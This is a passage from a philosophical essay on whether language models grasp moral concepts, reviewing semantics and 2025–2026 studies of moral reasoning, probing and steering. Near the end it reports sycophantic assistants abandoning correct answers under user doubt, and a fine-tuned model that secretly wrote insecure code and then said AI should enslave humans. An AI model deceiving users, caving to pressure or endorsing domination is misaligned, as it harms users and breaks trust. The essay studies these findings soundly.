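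Suppose the teacher trains a bigger classifier on ten thousand reports from the local newspaper. It might come to respond to suffering that a reporter has described sympathetically. We have no word for that category, which includes most of the cruelty in the newspaper and a few floods, but leaves out some cruelty to people the reporters disliked. "Cruel" would then be a poor translation of the classifier's output, and we would be wrong to say that it had misjudged the floods or that it had a narrow version of our concept.

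The words in a language model's output are less likely to have alien meanings, since they are English words with an English history, but what goes on inside the model could still be alien. A person's word can mean more than she understands by it, as "arthritis" did for Burge's patient. Similarly, a model could use "cruel" with its ordinary meaning even if the internal category that led it to produce the word matches cruelty only roughly.

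### What Anthropic means by "good"

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Unless it says otherwise, Anthropic uses words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical" there to mean "whatever these words normally mean", and it leaves their status to whichever theory about the nature of ethics is true. It says this is simplest if ordinary moral talk refers to something definite and the same for everyone, such as an objective truth, a natural kind or a privileged human consensus. But it allows that things may be more complicated, because ethics might depend on culture, express attitudes or involve some deep confusion.

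This wording fits externalism best. Anthropic uses "good" much as Putnam uses "elm", relying on the common language to determine what the word applies to, even if nobody at the company could say what that is. The natural kind is Boyd's view, and the privileged consensus resembles Jackson and Pettit's mature folk morality. A follower of Davidson could accept the wording too, since it amounts to saying that "good" is true of whatever is good. If Hare is right about what ordinary speakers do with "good", Anthropic is commending something when it uses the word. The wording does exclude a private definition, on which "good" would mean, say, whatever Anthropic's staff approve of. Anthropic can therefore be wrong about what is good, and so can the people who rate Claude's answers.

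Anthropic also says in the constitution that it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its theorising, and wants Claude to handle real situations well, as many people with no interest in moral theory do. This aim sounds closer to McDowell's account, in which a kind person can tell what a situation calls for without having a rule. It is compatible with the earlier statement, which is about what "good" applies to rather than the ability to recognise it.

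The constitution can make clear what Anthropic means by "good", but it can't guarantee that Claude means the same. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the word means nothing when Claude uses it, while on Green's view it has its ordinary meaning whether or not Claude understands it. If the constitution relies on ordinary meaning, it also inherits any gaps in that meaning. If nothing about the way English speakers use "cruel" settles whether it is cruel to keep hens in small cages, an instruction to avoid cruelty doesn't settle it either.

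## Evidence on whether language models' moral concepts go beyond their verdicts

When a language model outputs that it is cruel to beat a dog for amusement, it may only be reproducing what thousands of people have written. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that it grasps something more:

1. It gives correct verdicts on cases unlike those in its training text. Anyone who has learnt only which acts people call cruel should have trouble with an act that nobody has written about.
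2. It treats its verdicts as open to correction, and corrects them for relevant reasons. It should withdraw "cruel" when the user adds that the woman on the beach was pulling out a fish-hook, but not when the user adds that she was wearing a green hat.
3. It has an internal representation of cruelty that can come apart from its verdict. Suppose that a certain pattern of activity appears inside the model whenever it processes a description of a cruel act. If the pattern also appeared for hens in small cages, while the model's output was that there is nothing cruel about the cages, something in the model would reach further than its verdicts.

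### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 *Nature* paper. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it produces those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

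Haas and colleagues call their main worry the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. The model's training data may also have included the test questions and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend new questions, in versions that differ in both morally relevant and irrelevant ways. For example, it matters morally whether a man lies to his wife to hide a surprise party, but not whether he does it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

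"Competence" here means more than it does in "competent speaker". Calhoun understood the word "wrong" but did not respond to the considerations that made slavery wrong. On the truth-conditional account, a language model could likewise understand moral words without having moral competence. On the recognitional account, understanding moral words and having moral competence are more closely linked, because understanding is partly a matter of responding to what counts for and against a claim.

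Following Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists use "competence" and "performance" differently. For them, competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how it shows itself on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one failure therefore doesn't prove that a capacity is missing. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. People taking the same test also often get instructions and practice trials that the model doesn't.

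It is possible to overestimate or underestimate a language model's capacities. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a capacity because the model doesn't show it as a human would. Haas and colleagues worry mostly about the first mistake, but several of the studies below could lead readers to make the second.

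### New stories with irrelevant details

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. They gave each model short stories and asked which features mattered morally, how much each mattered and why, what to conclude overall, and what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

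The first experiment used 12 stories from published collections. The second used a new group of nearly 600 judges and 12 stories from an unpublished database. The researchers had reworked these stories to hide the relevant features among irrelevant ones and to remove morally loaded words. The table lists the models whose answers differed significantly from the public's.

| Task | Published stories | New stories |
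|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

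The differences are smaller than they may look in the table. Going by the scores for identifying relevant features, people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time for the published stories and 41 per cent for the new ones. The comparison also favoured the humans, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers for each story but used the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than other members of the public. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help much with such stories, or the judges didn't notice when it did.

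The second experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the models had trouble because the stories were unfamiliar or because the details made it harder to see what mattered. Still, the experiment is closer than most tests to what McDowell would ask for. A story with the loaded words removed resembles the neutral descriptions in Ida's notebook, and some of the models seemed to depend on the loaded words.

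A truth-conditional theorist needn't conclude much from this, since the farmer also overlooks a feature that matters. A recognitional theorist should care more, especially about the last task. Wright thinks that understanding a sentence involves knowing what would overturn one's judgement of it, and the models were fairly good at naming facts that might do so. But they were told to look for missing information. It would be stronger evidence if a model, unprompted, asked what the woman at the beach was doing to the child's hand before giving its verdict.

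### Listing the considerations

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since defended a more favourable view of models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, begin with MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics listing the points a good analysis should make. When models write an analysis of a dilemma, they miss many of these points. Zhu and Lazar think it is unfair to compare the models' essays with the philosophers' lists, so they asked models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas.

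Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics captured 83.6 per cent of the content of the human rubrics, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0 per cent. The models' essays had captured only 68 to 72 per cent. If competence is an underlying capacity, the models seem to have more of it than their essays showed.

However, four much smaller models did almost as well. Their rubrics captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, although their essays captured less than 60. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. Another explanation is that the test is easy. The score counts only how many of the philosophers' points appear in a model's list, so adding more points can't lower it. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, also judges whether two points are the same. An item such as "considers everyone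 affected" might match something in nearly every human rubric. One could check this by scoring each list against the rubric for a different dilemma. If a list scored nearly as well there, its original score would be little evidence that the model grasped the case.

On 100 dilemmas that they chose to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that only the 11 models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. These counts make it harder to say that the models merely remember less of what the philosophers know, but a point that only one side made isn't always a good one.

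For someone like Wright, these lists are better evidence of understanding than correct verdicts would be, because they include what counts for and against a judgement. A truth-conditional theorist could add that the models evidently have more information about what bears on a dilemma than they put into their essays. McDowell would be harder to satisfy, because a person could list both the disinherited son's feelings and his right to hear the will and still be unable to tell which matters more in that case. Zhu and Lazar distinguish having moral knowledge from organising it into a reasonable answer, and their rubrics mainly test the knowledge.

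### Changes that shouldn't matter

Researchers can also keep the morally relevant facts the same and change something else. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models dilemmas involving people from particular demographic groups. The text either named the group or gave clues from which the model had to infer it. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the model had to infer the group, and the difference remained when the model inferred it correctly.

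The rise is modest, but the models had the information they needed in both versions, so training seems to have taught them, in part, to be careful when certain labels appear. The farmer would be doing something similar if he learnt the rule "hurting animals counts too" but applied it only when somebody used the word "animal".

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine frontier models acting as agents in three simulated jobs. In one job, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that it must act immediately. Libert and colleagues wrote five wordings of the same facts and five levels of severity, from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

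They did not assume that either choice was right. They tested, among other things, whether a model's choices stayed the same when only the wording changed and moved consistently in one direction as the leak got worse. No model met their conditions in all three jobs, and a model that did well in one job did not necessarily do well in another. In the most extreme case, rewording the story changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

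This wavering is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put such a system in charge of a chemical plant, but it is less clear what it shows about understanding. Both choices in the stories are defensible, so a recognitional theorist who requires only that speakers get central cases right can accept some wavering. Consistency doesn't show understanding either. The farmer would pass the test about wording, since he would say that the beating wasn't cruel however we described it. But a girl who was just beginning to see that her uncle's silences were cruel might answer differently from one day to the next.

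### Whether the verdicts fit a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) test the more basic question of whether a model's choices fit a ranking of moral values. If a model weighs one moral value against another, we should be able to rank the values by the importance it gives them. Suppose a model treats injuring someone as worse than betraying a friend, betraying a friend as worse than desecrating a temple, and desecrating a temple as worse than injuring someone. No ranking fits these choices, because they violate transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

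Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast which of two wrongful acts, each described in one sentence, was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all.

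They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, and applied three tests:

- On the weak test, some single ranking has to fit all 21 choices, in the sense that the model gives the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 0.5 of being the worse one. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- The strict test raises the required probability to 0.9. Only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
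- The mixture test allows the model to draw at random from several rankings. This still restricts the probabilities. If the model always treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, then every ranking it draws from puts A above C, so it must always treat A as worse than C too. Only 13 sets passed.

Swapping the order of the two sentences changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, it almost reversed Grok's ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across severities and orders, four of the five models seemed to have a ranking much like most people's, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. But none of the individual sets of choices had the ranking that appeared in the averages.

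More than half of the sets of choices fitted a ranking. Random choices across the 21 pairs would do so only about once in 416 attempts, so the models were not choosing at random. But some of that consistency may have nothing to do with morality. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same order, a model that always picked the first sentence would fit a ranking perfectly, and the ranking would reverse when the sentences were swapped. Wasson and colleagues accept that a model could pass their tests without responding to moral content.

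I don't think these results count much against a model's understanding of "wrong". All the acts in the test were supposed to be wrong, and somebody can see that theft and betrayal are both wrong while being very bad at judging which is worse. If a model ranks A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, a truth-conditional theorist would say that at least one of those verdicts is false, but we already accept that human speakers make some false judgements. People also change their moral judgements when they see the cases in a different order. The results count more heavily against the claim that these models weigh values in a stable way.

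Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning because they needed the probabilities for the first word of the answer. They note that models that elaborate before answering have reached different conclusions in other studies, and they leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more orderly.

### Correcting a verdict

If a model elaborates in a new conversation and reaches a different conclusion, it has not corrected itself, because it has no earlier verdict to correct. Tests that reword a story or swap two sentences don't show correction either, since each version is a separate run. These tests show what a verdict depends on. To test correction, we would have to give the model its own verdict and a reason to change it.

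*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes identifying the kind of argument a model has given and then asking the critical questions that go with that kind. This assumes that a mere imitation of reasoning will fail when someone challenges its particular steps. If a model's output condemns Hobbs because the beating caused needless suffering, one could ask what would have made the suffering necessary. A good answer would be some evidence of understanding. However, a person can be very good at defending a bad verdict, as Calhoun was, and a model trained on a vast number of human arguments might be too.

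Comparing a good challenge with a bad one would be more informative. In one conversation, the user tells the model about the fish-hook, and in another he says only that he doesn't think the woman was cruel. A model that changes its verdict in both is giving way to the user. This is a real danger, because Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that the AI assistants of the time often abandoned correct factual answers when a user expressed doubt.

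If a model changed its verdict only for the fish-hook, Wright would have much of what he asks for. Platts would probably want to know whether the correction carried over to other cases. If a user persuaded a model that it was wrong about hens in small cages, the reply "I was wrong" would mean little by itself, since those words are common in the training text. But if the model also changed its verdict about the parrot in the dark shed, which the user had never mentioned, it would be treating its old verdict as a mistake about cruelty and not just as a sentence about hens that the user disliked.

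### Moral categories inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Half were base models, which had only learnt to predict text, and half had further training to follow instructions. The researchers looked for five moral categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For care, the method was roughly this:

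1. Give the model short descriptions of violations of care, and average the activations. Do the same for a contrasting set of descriptions, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, *v*.
2. Give the model Reddit posts that people have already sorted by moral category, and check whether the posts about care lie further along *v* than the others.
3. While the model is producing an answer, add some multiple of *v* to its activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and see whether the answer changes.

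The directions separated the posts in line with human judgements and were already present in the base models. Adding them shifted the models' moral outputs as the researchers expected.

The third step is important because the first two show only that the model contains information about care. If we could read the farmer's brain, we would probably find some sign that he knew the dog was in pain, but this knowledge doesn't lead him to call the beating cruel. Similarly, detecting moral content in a model with a probe doesn't show that the content guides the model's judgement. The third step shows that the direction can affect the model's output, but not how much the model relies on that direction when nobody is interfering with it.

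Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined three small base models, OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. He agrees that detecting moral content is a low bar, and asks how a model's moral categories are related. For each of six categories, he trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell moral sentences from similar neutral ones. He then measured how similar the probes' directions were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. So the models distinguish the categories, but the categories also have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson allows that this common element might be emotional salience rather than morality. He also trained each probe on only 64 sentences.

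Reblitz-Richardson then used dilemmas in which two categories conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. New probes distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2 per cent accuracy, and their directions were partly made up of the directions for the two conflicting categories. He concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself rather than a judgement that already resolves it.

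A representation of that kind would be close to the third sort of evidence. But he trained the probes to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences and never trained one to detect a judgement about what the nurse should have done, so the fact that he found no such judgement means little. Nobody had asked the models for a verdict either, so there was none that the representation could have differed from.

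Researchers find such a direction by using examples that people or other models have labelled. To assess whether a model's grasp of a moral concept consists in that direction, as a truth-conditional theorist might say, we would have to look at cases without labels, as with the ten-case classifier. A direction for cruelty that responded strongly to caged hens, in a model whose training text mostly treated the cages as harmless, would be much more interesting than one that matched the existing opinions of Reddit users.

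A recognitional theorist has to decide whether activity inside a model can show understanding. Dummett wanted understanding to be visible in a speaker's use of language, and a direction in a model's activations that never affected its output would not be visible there. But researchers can observe activations, much as De Neys could measure hesitation and sweating in students who gave the wrong answer. If a model's activations distinguished cruel acts from others when its words did not, the model would be recognising something, even if we hesitated to say that it understood the word "cruel".

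### Narrow training with wide effects

Other evidence of a general moral representation comes from training a model to do one bad thing and seeing what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

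The assistant wrote insecure code in both cases, but it was deceiving somebody in only one of them. The result is hard to explain if a model simply stores separate verdicts about code, slavery and everything else. The verdicts seem to be connected, so that a change to one kind of conduct affects the others. If so, training a model to treat beating dogs as cruel might also change its outputs about hens and parrots.

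What connects these behaviours need not be a concept of wrongness. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported finding a feature inside such a model that helped to produce the malicious answers and was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The training may have made the model imitate a type of person who appears often in fiction, someone who would both sabotage your code and want to enslave you. To imitate this type well, a model needs to know what kinds of bad conduct go together, which is part of understanding moral words on Jackson and Pettit's account. But villains in fiction mostly do what their authors and readers already consider wicked. A model could learn the type perfectly and still have the farmer's blind spot if no story had presented keeping hens as something a villain does.
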